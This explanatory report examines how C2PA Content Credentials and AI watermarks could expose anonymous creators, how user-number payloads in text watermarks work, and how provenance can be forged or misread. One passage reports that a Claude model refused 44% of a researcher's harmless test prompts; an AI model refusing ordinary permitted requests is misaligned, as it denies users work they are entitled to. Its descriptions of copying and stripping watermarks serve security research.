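The nurse could also delete the manifest before she sends the picture, but this works only if the file holds the sole copy. If a manifest store holds another, a hostile government can recover the record she deleted, just as a journalist can recover one that a social network discarded.

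The World Privacy Forum reported that manifest stores were still rare in 2025, but it found several early examples. A large content delivery network, which keeps copies of websites' files around the world, automatically stored the images it processed along with their provenance data. A research prototype put manifests on a file system spread over many computers and made them searchable. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recognises that manifest stores create privacy risks and recommends ways to reduce them.

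### WITNESS's scenarios

The most detailed study of these risks is WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which the group launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026. WITNESS co-chaired the C2PA task force on threats and harms (WITNESS, 2022). Its *Human Rights In Standards* (2025) describes this work as an attempt to build human rights into a technical specification.

A companion paper contains the technical research behind the study's seven scenarios, each of which is a story about a fictional person or organisation, such as a journalist, a filmmaker or a human rights group. Security engineers use a similar method when they take a design, imagine an opponent and work out what the opponent could do, which is a good way to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

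Techdirt, which quotes the study at length, reports four routes to exposure:

- A law or a platform's policy can require people to attach their identity before they publish.
- A program can add a name, a caption or a device identifier without making clear who will be able to read it.
- Locations, times and device details can form a pattern across many files, even if no single file is sensitive. WITNESS imagines a state agency that copies a manifest store and maps an activist photographer's movements over several months.
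- Signing and checking can leave logs on other people's servers. Across a whole country, these could show who makes and who reads which material.

The second of these routes exposes the documentary filmmaker whose editing software attaches her account details by default. Her choice of software is limited because her international distributors require a program that supports Content Credentials. The setting does no harm for most of the year, but then she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She exports the clip for the press freedom organisation without checking its credentials, and the program adds her name through the CAWG extension. Even if she had opened the advanced panel, she might not have understood the setting, because the panel is written for users who know the C2PA specifications.

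The story is plausible because it doesn't require an attack on the software or a government's involvement. The filmmaker only has to make the ordinary mistake of not looking for a setting she doesn't know about. Anyone who gets the clip can read her name in the manifest, so she depends on everyone who receives it to notice the problem and remove the manifest.

In another scenario, a far more careful human rights organisation documents war crimes in a conflict zone and submits the footage to a monitoring body. The files do not name the organisation, but they contain the signature of the tool that made them. In safer regions, the organisation publishes footage made with the same tool under its own name, because courts and monitoring bodies value a verified source. This public archive proves that it uses the tool.

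The footage from the conflict zone then enters a semi-public record, because services that index manifests from across the web let anyone search for the tool's signature. A state agency that already knows the organisation works in the area finds the signature in both the anonymous footage and the archive, and can connect them without a surveillance programme. Only people using the tool in that region at that time could have made the footage, and there are too few of them for the maker to stay anonymous.

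This scenario depends on more assumptions than the filmmaker's. Indexing services would have to cover both sets of files, the manifests would have to survive publication, and the tool would have to be unusual. If half the aid groups in the region used it, the match would prove little. But an organisation that takes the precaution of building its own secure camera app, or buying one made for human rights work, may well end up with an unusual tool that makes the organisation easier to recognise.

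Techdirt mentions other scenarios, in which a government uses a law against disinformation to trace a reporter, or an anonymous video producer's precautions fail. In another scenario, a local newsroom works with a foreign partner to hide its part in an investigation, but the credentials reveal it. At the launch, a representative of Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, described a scenario in which a reader loses the chance of a role after checking online material the government dislikes.

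### From 40,000 people to 12

In the war crimes scenario, an investigator could combine details to shrink the anonymity set, the group of people who might have made the video. Suppose the video's manifest names a tool with 40,000 users worldwide. The landscape shows the region, and 300 of the users live there. The time stamp gives the week, and 12 of the 300 used the tool that week.

Researchers often measure such clues in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so a fact that reduces a group from *N* people to *n* is worth log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. Picking out one person from about 8 billion takes 32.9 bits.

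| What the investigator knows | People left | Bits gained | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 billion | 0 | 32.9 |
| The tool | 40,000 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| The region | 300 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| The week | 12 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The tool's name provides more than half of the information needed to identify the maker, although it looks like the least personal fact in the file. Each of the three facts would be harmless alone. Many people live in the region, and many people worldwide use the tool.

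The last 3.6 bits is the right figure only if all 12 people are equally likely to have made the video, and usually they are not. If the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them, a known activist, made it, and the other 11 equally share the remaining 50%, the uncertainty falls to 2.7 bits. That is about the same as with six or seven equally likely suspects.

A second video can narrow the group further. Suppose the same certificate signed a video from another town a month later, and 15 of the tool's users were active there. The maker must belong to both groups. If only two people do, one more bit of information is enough to identify the maker. One-use certificates are useful because they prevent outsiders from linking the videos by certificate, even though they hide nothing from the issuer.

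The investigator also has to find out who the 12 people are, because the manifest does not list them. The tool's maker may know from its customer accounts, and the certificate's issuer may know from its logs, but an outsider without access to those records learns only that the group is small. The human rights organisation was easier to find because it had published its own link to the tool.

Even without the final step, a group of 12 is poor protection from some opponents. A court would not convict someone on a one in 12 chance, but a security service might search all 12 homes, including those of the 11 households that had nothing to do with the video.

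Wider adoption would make the maker harder to identify. If the tool had ten times as many users everywhere, 120 people would remain as possible makers instead of 12, and the investigator would need another 3.3 bits of information. This is a good reason to build Content Credentials into popular phones rather than specialist apps, as long as the phones don't add other identifying details.

### Has this happened to anybody?

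There appears to be no documented case in which Content Credentials exposed the maker of a real photograph or video. WITNESS's scenarios are fictional, so they cannot show how often such exposure happens.

The World Privacy Forum's review used a different method, but it doesn't provide a frequency either. From October 2023 to June 2025, its researchers read the specifications, developers' documentation and academic papers, followed public discussions among developers, and interviewed people who had built or used C2PA tools. They concluded that the standard affects privacy, identity and the measurement of trust. Software can redact some, but not all, sensitive data. Identity systems run by companies and governments can connect to the standard, and the absence of a manifest can count against a file.

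A technical expert who had tested C2PA on an election observation mission warned that wider adoption increases "the threat of persecution through metadata", because the metadata can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. This is the closest thing to field evidence in the review, but it is a prediction, not a report of harm.

The lack of known cases is little reassurance. Major deployments began in 2025, according to Paquin, and manifest stores were rare at the time. Many social networks discard manifests, which happens to protect people. A security service that traced a source this way would have no reason to announce it, and the source might blame a careless colleague. More material will carry manifests in future because version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA announced in February 2026, extends them to live video and plain text documents.

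### The gap between the standard and the products

A person who helped draft the C2PA standard told the World Privacy Forum that people should judge its specifications separately from the products that use them. The comment was about forged files with valid credentials, but the distinction also matters for privacy. C2PA's guidance for product designers requires them to disclose what data they collect and to get clear consent from creators before collecting any. A program that attached a filmmaker's name without asking would go against this guidance, but its files would still pass every technical check.

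The distinction between the standard and the products built on it is fair up to a point, because a company's careless default is the fault of that company, not of the people behind the standard. The products differ a great deal. One design program lets creators attach verified names and social media accounts, while some AI image generators automatically add a record of how a picture was made, which need not name anyone.

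But the nurse and the filmmaker use products made by companies, and the World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's designers cannot force companies to implement the standard properly. The guidance on consent also leaves a gap. It covers data that a product gathers about creators, while WITNESS's complaint concerns the requests that software sends to other servers when it signs or checks a file. A company could ask permission for everything it writes into the manifest without mentioning that its software contacts the time-stamp authority.

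### Is identity really optional?

C2PA's main defence is that nobody has to identify themselves. In an early version of the specification, C2PA promised that "creators and publishers" would "always have control" over provenance data. The current design supports much of this. A nurse, for example, can use her phone without registering as a journalist or proving to C2PA who she is.

However, the promise covers two groups whose interests can conflict. A publisher may want a full record of who made a film, to protect its reputation and rights, while the film's maker may want to stay anonymous. If both have control, the one with more bargaining power will usually decide.

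Default settings also weaken the defence, because many people don't know they have a choice. In *Big Tech's standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line* (Goldman, 2025), Kate Kaye says that many people think of the system as content labelling and don't realise how much identifiable information it may contain. Goldman reports that Meta and Adobe generally let creators choose whether to take part, but that TikTok opts its users in automatically. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA. An automatic credential does not necessarily threaten privacy, since a label on a video made with TikTok's AI tools does not have to include a name, but a default that attaches account details, like the filmmaker's, is much more dangerous.

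Goldman notes that content may look less trustworthy if its creator does not opt in to credentials. This hardly matters for a holiday photograph, but a freelance reporter who needs editors to believe her pictures may have little real choice. Laws that require credentials would reduce that choice further.

The filmmaker's distributors required software that supports Content Credentials, but nothing in the story suggests that they wanted her name on private files. Their requirement exposed her only in combination with a bad default and an unchecked export. If the program had left her name off by default and let her add it to particular films, she could have satisfied the distributors and sent the clip without her name. The clip would still have contained the program's name and a certificate, which she could not have left out without giving up the credential.

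## Can a watermark in AI output identify the person who asked for it?

Suppose the nurse who photographed the hospital kitchen also asks an AI model to turn her notes into a letter to the newspaper. Text she copies into an email has no manifest, but the pattern of its words may contain a watermark, which she cannot see or simply delete. Google and Anthropic say the watermarks in their models' text show only that the model probably helped to write it. Researchers have designed watermarks that contain a user's ID number, and a provider that adopted one could trace the letter to the nurse's account.

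### How a text watermark works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "grey" or "overcast", and the software normally uses a random number to choose.

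With a watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check how well the text matches the result.

Google DeepMind published the best-known method, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it. According to *Watermarking* (2026), a technical paper on auditing such marks, Google tested it on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini models and found no significant fall in users' feedback. The method holds a small tournament for each token:

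1. The model draws a set of candidate tokens from its usual probabilities.
2. The software computes a hash from a secret key, the preceding tokens (generally four) and each candidate, and reduces the hash to a 0 or a 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and chance settles a tie.
4. The winners meet again under another key, until one token remains.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, writes the value of candidate *x* in round *ℓ* as *g*ₗ(*x*, *c*) = hash(*k*ₗ, *c*, *x*) mod 2, where *c* is the preceding tokens and *k*ₗ is the key for that round. A detector that holds the keys recalculates these values for every token in a text and averages them. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 because the values behave like coin tosses, while marked text averages higher.

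A longer text gives stronger evidence. Suppose a detector uses one value per token and finds that 60% of the values are 1. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about one time in ten in a text of 50 tokens, but about three times in a thousand in a text of 200 tokens.

Even so, detection is far from certain. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. It did little better than guessing on computer code, where the model often has only one correct choice. A one-page letter could plausibly escape detection, although these figures do not measure Google's or Anthropic's own systems, whose settings are secret.

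### From "this model" to a user number

The detector described so far gives only a yes-or-no result, so the mark has no payload. The simplest way to add the user's identity is to give each customer a different key. The provider then tests a text against every customer's key to find the one that fits. The text looks the same to a reader as it would with a shared key.

Identifying the person gets harder as the number of customers grows. If each wrong key has a 1% chance of seeming to match the text, a search through a million customers' keys produces about 10,000 false matches. The provider would need a much stricter test, and therefore a longer text. Police who already have 12 suspects would need to try only 12 keys.

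Other schemes write a number, called the payload, into the text. A payload of *b* bits can take 2ᵇ values, so 20 bits are enough to number about a million users, 32 bits about 4.3 billion, and 33 bits everyone alive. The clues in the war crimes video still left 12 possible people, but a payload of this size could identify a single account.

A common way to write the number is to have each token carry one bit of it. The key and the preceding tokens determine which bit. If that bit is 1, the software favours candidates whose hash gives a 1, and if it is 0, it favours the others. The detector later counts each token as a vote for 1 or 0 on the bit it carries. With 32 bits in 300 tokens, each bit gets only about nine votes on average, and some get fewer. *HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives how long a text must be for every bit to get at least one vote with a chosen probability.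 For 32 bits and a probability of 99%, the length is about 259 tokens.

Some designs avoid dividing the tokens in this way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*, split the vocabulary anew at each step, with one group for each bit of the message. For the message 110111, the most common bit is 1, so the software favours tokens from the five groups whose bit is 1. The detector then looks for groups that appear more often than chance would predict. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, let every token carry a little evidence about every bit. Their software gives each candidate token a separate 0 or 1 for each bit of the message and prefers candidates that match the message in the most places. Neither design's detector has to try every possible message, as the detectors in some earlier schemes did.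 Trying them all is practical for 8 bits, which allow 256 messages, but not for 32.

### What Anthropic says about Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with EU rules. It said the mark carries no payload. The key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, and Anthropic says that neither the mark nor the key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. Images and some other files get a Content Credential, which the company says also contains no identifying information.

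Users cannot turn the watermark off, and it applies worldwide, so a user in Brazil or India receives marked text because of a European law. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, asked why the company could not mark text only for EU users, since the method works while the model is running and requires no retraining. Somebody replied that a provider cannot know where a text will end up.

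Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the watermark is also present when customers use supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The company has been adding it to older models too, although on some of them the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The detector is in private preview. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and some businesses can use it to check their own output. The newspaper and the police could therefore ask for access, but the list does not mention individual users such as the nurse.

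Many users did not believe that the mark was anonymous. Nemecek and colleagues describe the claim that it secretly encodes identity as one of four that spread online within days, and they conclude that neither side can prove its case. Anthropic could identify who requested a text by giving each customer a separate key, without adding any payload. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test could distinguish separate keys from a shared one, so they want independent auditors to inspect how the company manages its keys.

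The best outside evidence comes from Desyatirikov, who tested Claude between September and November 2026 using only prompts and answers. The final version of the test asked a model to write a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. Changing the last digit changes the input to a watermark's hash, so a watermark should push the model towards a different fruit. This effect should be the same whatever sentence comes before the number.

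On Claude Fable 5.1, which carried the mark, the share of answers naming the favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits. It varied by only 7 and 12 points on two models that Anthropic had not yet marked. After Anthropic listed those two as marked, the share varied by 47 points on Claude Sonnet 5, in a pattern much like Fable's, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change. Two newer marked models also had patterns like Fable's.

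Shared keys would produce patterns this similar. But the formal result for Fable was inconclusive, because the model refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. In the same test, another developer's model, which has no watermark, showed a shift as large as Fable's. Desyatirikov argues that if the shift does come from the watermark, Fable can't be using a fresh key for every request, but it could be using a small pool of keys.

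Two customers could use the same method to test for customer keys by sending the same prompts and comparing the results. Clearly different patterns would suggest that Anthropic was using different keys or payloads for them, so Nemecek and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that no outside test could detect customer keys. However, the comparison would take thousands of answers from each account, and it would miss a key used for only one customer unless that customer took part in the test.

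### What the provider's own records could reveal

If Anthropic's description is accurate, the mark in the nurse's letter does not identify her. An investigator can still use it to learn which company to ask. If that company has kept her chat, it can search its records for the letter and find the account, the time and the prompt. The prompt may reveal more than the letter, because it contains her original notes. Anthropic's assurance covers the watermark and its key, not what the company could find by searching its records.

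An investigator who guessed the right company could ask it to search for the letter without a watermark, and a search by meaning might find the letter even if somebody had paraphrased it. With a watermark, the investigator does not have to ask every provider in turn. Anyone who checks a text with a provider's detection service also has to send the provider that text, which may give it the copy it needs for a search.

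| Mark or record | What it can show | What an investigator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mark without a payload | That the model probably helped to write the text | The provider's stored chats |
| Separate key for each customer | Whose key fits the text | All the keys and the customer list |
| Payload with a user number | The number, if enough bits survive | The key and the customer list |
| Stored chats | The account, the prompt and the time | A copy or close paraphrase of the text |

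A user number matters most when the provider has deleted the chats, because the text can still be linked to the account for as long as the provider keeps the key and the customer list. Including the number would therefore reduce the protection that users get from a company that stores little data. If the nurse used an app that another business had built on the model, the number might identify only that business, and the investigator would have to ask that business for its records.

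### How reliable are user numbers?

HiMark has the most striking recent result. Zhu, Chen and colleagues put 32 bits into texts of 300 tokens, had another program paraphrase the texts, and reported an "extraction accuracy" of 90.01%. This figure doesn't necessarily mean that the detector recovers the right user nine times out of ten, though a reader could easily take it that way.

The figure is almost certainly the share of individual bits that are right. HiMark's detector decides each bit by a separate vote, and with the wrong key its "bit accuracy" was 50.63%. Random guessing would get about half of the individual bits right, but would almost never get a whole 32-bit number right. The competing schemes also fell to about 50% after paraphrasing.

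If each bit has a 90.01% chance of being right, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance that all 32 are right is 0.9001³², or about 3.4%. The same calculation works for QuantileMark, a scheme with a 24-bit payload that Zhu, Huang and Wan (2026) also tested on texts of 300 tokens.

| Scheme | Text | Bits right | Whole number right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiMark, 32 bits | Unedited | 97.3% | 42% |
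| HiMark, 32 bits | Paraphrased | 90.0% | 3.4% |
| QuantileMark, 24 bits | Unedited | 98.9% | 77% |
| QuantileMark, 24 bits | Paraphrased | 76.4% | 0.2% |

Errors are probably not independent, because some texts give the model more freedom than others and so carry a stronger mark throughout. Gloaguen and colleagues report accuracy both for single bits and for the whole number, which allows a rough check. In a version of their scheme based on SynthID-Text, the detector read 87.2% of the bits in a 16-bit payload correctly. If errors were independent, it would get the whole number right 11% of the time, but it did so 15.8% of the time. The 3.4% figure for HiMark may therefore be somewhat too low.

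Error correction improves the odds of recovering the whole number by using some of the bits for redundancy. Suppose a provider takes a 10-bit number and writes each bit three times, which uses 30 bits. If 90% of the bits survive, a majority vote among the three copies is right 97.2% of the time, and all ten bits are right about 75% of the time. But ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 users. Protecting a 32-bit number this way would take 96 bits, or about 900 tokens at HiMark's density, and the provider would still recover the whole number only about 40% of the time. Better codes need less redundancy, but with one bit in ten wrong, even an ideal code could get only about 17 reliable bits out of 32, enough for roughly 130,000 users.

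*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a better design. It adds a check bit to each block of the message, which reveals an odd number of errors, and the decoder uses its confidence in each bit to correct them. With 36 bits in 200 tokens, which is less than a page of text, it recovered the whole message 91.7% of the time. Thirty-six bits can represent about 69 billion different numbers.

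Paraphrasing is still a serious obstacle. Gloaguen and colleagues had the model GPT-5-mini rewrite texts with 32-bit payloads, and the share of correct bits fell to about 50% in all seven schemes they tested. When they set the marks to disturb the text as little as possible, changing 10% of the words made it almost impossible to recover an entire number. HiMark's much better result comes from a different paraphrasing program on light settings. The tests are also hard to compare. MPAC, an older scheme that both Zhu teams used for comparison, kept 72% of its bits after paraphrasing in the QuantileMark study but no more than 53% in the HiMark study, which used a longer payload and weaker marks.

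Deployed systems also have less room for a payload if they must preserve the quality of the text. The SynthID-Text version of Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme recovered a full 32-bit number from only 0.3% of unedited texts of 250 to 350 tokens. If Anthropic simply added a user number to its present kind of watermark, it could not expect to read that number from a short letter.

A number decoded with some errors can still expose a user. Suppose a provider gives a million customers random 32-bit numbers and its detector gets 90% of the bits right. The provider could list every customer whose number differs from the decoded one in six places or fewer. The right person would be on the list about 96% of the time, together with about 270 others. An investigator who knew that the writer worked at a particular hospital could probably then identify them. If the police already had 12 suspects, including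 the writer, the chance that any of the 11 innocent ones would be on the list is about 0.3%. Detectors rarely recover the whole number correctly, which makes these marks look safer for users than they are. A list like this can also lead to false accusations.

### If a court or government can give the orders

Zhu and colleagues, who designed QuantileMark, accept that a watermark containing a user's number raises fears of surveillance, but argue that the risk is limited. In their ethics statement, they call the watermark passive because it matters only if the user shares the text publicly. They add that the number means nothing to third parties, since only the provider can extract it and connect it to a real person. They ask providers to do this strictly for safety and compliance, under strong privacy policies.

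Gloaguen and colleagues are more worried about the provider. They warn that users may be unable to find out what a mark contains or who can read it, which gives the provider power over them. They recommend clear disclosure, payloads limited to a specific purpose, and procedures for managing the keys.

A watermark doesn't transmit anything, so a draft that never leaves the nurse's laptop exposes her no more than an unmarked draft would. But the watermark can reach others even if she never publishes the text. If she sends her letter to one journalist, anyone who later obtains it from the newspaper, through a search or a leak, also has the watermark.

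The claim about third parties holds for ordinary readers and thieves without the key, but not for a court that can order the provider to decode the text and look up the number. Zhu and colleagues describe the provider as "the ultimate root of trust for identity resolution", which also makes it the obvious recipient of such an order. A privacy policy may restrain the company's staff, but it does not bind a government with the legal power to override it. Critics made the same objection to Apple's photo scan.

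Anthropic's claim holds up better, if it is accurate. If the mark in a letter contains no user number and the company used the same keys for everyone, the company cannot later extract a name from it, even under a government order. The government could still demand the stored chats. It could also order the company to start using a separate key for each customer, or for one customer it wanted to watch. The change could be quick because the method needs no retraining, and users would see no difference in the text. The warning from Gloaguen and colleagues is therefore more serious when a government can compel the provider.

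A user number would also make it easy to trace many people at once. Gloaguen and colleagues' detector took about 70 milliseconds to decode a 16-bit payload from a text of 350 tokens. At that speed, one machine could process a million texts in about 19 hours. Many social media posts are too short to hold a readable number, but essays, leaflets and open letters are often long enough. A provider that kept every chat could run a similar search without a payload, so the payload is most useful for tracing when a provider deletes its chat records.

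Identifying the user would not always require a court order. Guo and colleagues mention employees who misuse a company's private AI system as one reason to put such marks into text. If the nurse wrote her letter with a model that the hospital runs for its staff, the hospital would hold both the key and the list of users. None of QuantileMark's safeguards would protect her, because the hospital she was complaining about would also be the provider that can read the number.

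## Can false provenance discredit real material or blame the wrong person?

An investigator who follows a manifest or a watermark back to the nurse assumes that the trace is accurate, but people can forge traces or misread them. Fraudsters and propagandists benefit if a fake looks certified, and a police chief benefits if viewers mistake real footage of officers beating a demonstrator for AI output. Someone with a grudge can also mark content as coming from a person or company that did not produce it, so that the nurse is blamed for a threatening letter or an AI company is blamed for an obscene picture.

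The liar's dividend is researchers' term for the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. It is older than generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that people were already calling real footage from places such as Syria false fifteen years ago. In response, he and his colleagues at WITNESS began building tools for verifiable recordings. Provenance systems are therefore partly a defence against this harm, but they might also cause it.

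### Fakes with valid credentials

A Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image of a pug in 2025, and other products have failed in similar ways. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. YouTube also labelled one of his videos "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it.

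A forger can sometimes get a valid manifest for an AI image without defeating a camera's security, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced 500 AI images that had both an AI watermark and a valid manifest mentioning only an ordinary edit. A tool that checks only the manifest would not detect that AI made them. The researchers' tool compared the manifest with the watermark and sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed and cropped copies. But this works only if the watermark survives and the tool has the right detector. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

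Apple's Reference Image mode on the iPhone 18 Pro signs picture data at the camera's sensor, which leaves less room for tampering. But according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers asked what the signature proves if somebody photographs a screen. The signature would still be valid, since the sensor did record those pixels.

### Five security goals

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is an independent security analysis of C2PA's specifications, several checking tools and the programme that certifies products. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

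UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* models C2PA's signing and checking steps mathematically and analyses them with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. This program works out the essentially different ways an exchange could have gone, given what one party saw. It assumes an attacker who can intercept, copy and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. The analysis found that the camera and the checking tool will have the same signed statements about a picture but may have different time stamps for it. Nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so an attacker can swap it undetected.

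The researchers tested two goals that C2PA claims to meet and added three that they consider essential.

| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the credentials | Yes | Tools may accept revoked certificates, so a forger with a stolen key can sign false credentials |
| Detect changes to the protected parts of a file | Yes | The same forger can sign the changed file |
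| Agree on the time stamp | No | An attacker can replace it |
| Give the same answer in every approved tool | No | Approved tools contradict each other |
| Detect any change to the file | No | The standard lets signers leave some parts unprotected |

Nikon revoked the certificate behind Horshack's forgery in November 2025. More than six months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a picture's location unprotected, and the researchers changed the location without triggering a warning. This would restore some of the nurse's deniability about where she took her photograph, but it would also let someone make a photograph of a real massacre appear to come from another country.

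Credentials can also fail without an attack. A picture from an Arizona election office passed its credential check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than the time between those two checks. An official who wanted a picture like this dismissed could wait for its credential to fail.

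The finding that C2PA fails all five goals needs some qualification. UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a February announcement of a talk by two of the researchers, said the standard makes its signed statements tamper-evident. The two claims are compatible because someone without a signing key cannot secretly alter those statements, but someone with a stolen key can if the checking tool ignores revocation. Changing the time stamp or an unprotected location does not require a stolen key.

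C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect readers' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues propose letting tools download a list of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal much less about readers, but the standard forbids such lists.

C2PA does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. According to the researchers, version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA could fairly say that it never promised three of the five goals, but a reader who sees a date next to a verified picture will probably assume the date is verified too.

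### Which checks deserve confidence?

Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, studied what they call reversal attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, a trivial AI edit can make a genuine photograph look synthetic. An attacker can also strip the marks from an AI picture and use a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. A checking tool can catch this only if somebody has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date.

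An attacker can discredit a photograph without altering it by having an AI model make a close imitation. A detector correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as evidence against the original. Young and colleagues say the only trustworthy protection against such claims is a digital signature on the original file.

They also listed 60 combinations of results that a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint could give for one file. Only 20 gave high confidence, and those 20 came down to two situations:

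- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches.
- The file has lost its manifest, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of the manifest, and the hash in that copy matches.

This does not mean that a third of real files would pass, because the combinations are not equally common and the study assumed that a company had created and signed the file on secure servers using all three methods. Young and colleagues recommend using Content Credentials together with a watermark. A watermark alone cannot show that a file is an exact copy, and they consider fingerprints useful mainly for manual investigations.

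Both situations require an exact copy of the signed file. If a social network compresses a photograph, the hash no longer matches, so the version most people see may not qualify even though nobody tampered with it. Young and colleagues would show the public only high-confidence results, which avoids misleading labels but leaves many real pictures unlabeled.

Signing on an offline device is also less secure, especially on a personal computer, whose owner can modify any program on it. People who film abuses during an internet shutdown may have no alternative, so the recordings officials most want to dismiss may end up with the weakest credentials.

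Young and colleagues suggest that a shared system of manifest stores could help photographers prove that their originals came first, though the same stores could help a hostile government find the photographers.

### Copying somebody else's watermark

An attacker needs a signing key to forge a manifest, but may need only one marked picture to copy an image watermark. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports tests on two known watermarks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, in which an attacker transferred the mark from a single picture to an unrelated one. The detectors, set to wrongly accept 1% of unmarked pictures, accepted 92% to 97% of the Tree-Ring forgeries and all of the Gaussian Shading forgeries. The attacker used the same openly available image model that had made the marked pictures, which probably helped.

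PP-Mark, the paper's own design, accepted fewer than 1% of forgeries in a related test. However, the attacker had copied marks from the two older schemes. The result shows that PP-Mark rarely accepts those marks as its own, which is easier than rejecting a copied PP-Mark watermark.

A company may not find out that somebody is copying its mark. According to *Reject and Report* (2026), one existing defence accepted up to 46% of one type of forgery. The forgeries it rejected looked like unmarked pictures, so the company would have no reason to change its keys or warn social networks.

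*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) finds that a forger without inside access cannot avoid some distortion, which a detector might pick up. But making a watermark harder to forge can make it easier to remove. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) reports this trade-off in earlier schemes and describes a new one that identified the owner correctly 96.3% of the time under forgery attacks. An error rate of about one in 27 is good for research but far too high for a criminal accusation.

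Text watermarks can also be forged. *MarkSec* (2026) explains that the forger usually has to learn the hidden pattern first, so a single short example is unlikely to be enough.

Who gets blamed depends on the watermark's payload. Claude's watermark contains no user number, so a copy of it could make the nurse's own words look AI-written or get Anthropic blamed for a stranger's text, but it could not link the text to her account. If watermarks included user numbers to help trace criminals, anyone able to copy a user's mark, including a criminal, could frame that user.

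Even a genuine number identifies only an account. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that people share accounts and lose control of them, and that the person who publishes a picture may not have generated it.

### One million essays

Detectors make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October that Google's SynthID detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted the images denied this, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. Some of the flags may still have been correct, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

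Five mistakes are easy to investigate one by one, but a detector that schools use routinely would make far more. If schools checked one million essays that students wrote themselves and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, the result would be 10,000 false accusations.

How much a teacher should trust a flag also depends on how many students cheat. If *π* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*). Jia and colleagues use this formula to show that when 1% of the material is synthetic, only about 48% of the flags from a detector with *t* = 90% and *f* = 1% are correct. The table keeps *t* at 90% and varies *π* and *f*.

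| False-positive rate | False accusations per million human-written essays | Flags correct if AI wrote 1% of all essays | If 10% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 15% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags 10,000 of every million essays that honest students write, no matter how many other students cheat. This is true even when half of all essays come from AI and 99% of the flags are correct.

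Repeated checks make a false accusation more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays without AI has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. Students who cheat can paraphrase the AI's text to avoid detection. If AI wrote 10% of the essays and paraphrasing cuts the share of these that the detector flags from 90% to 30%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 91% to 77%, and honest students are flagged as often as before.

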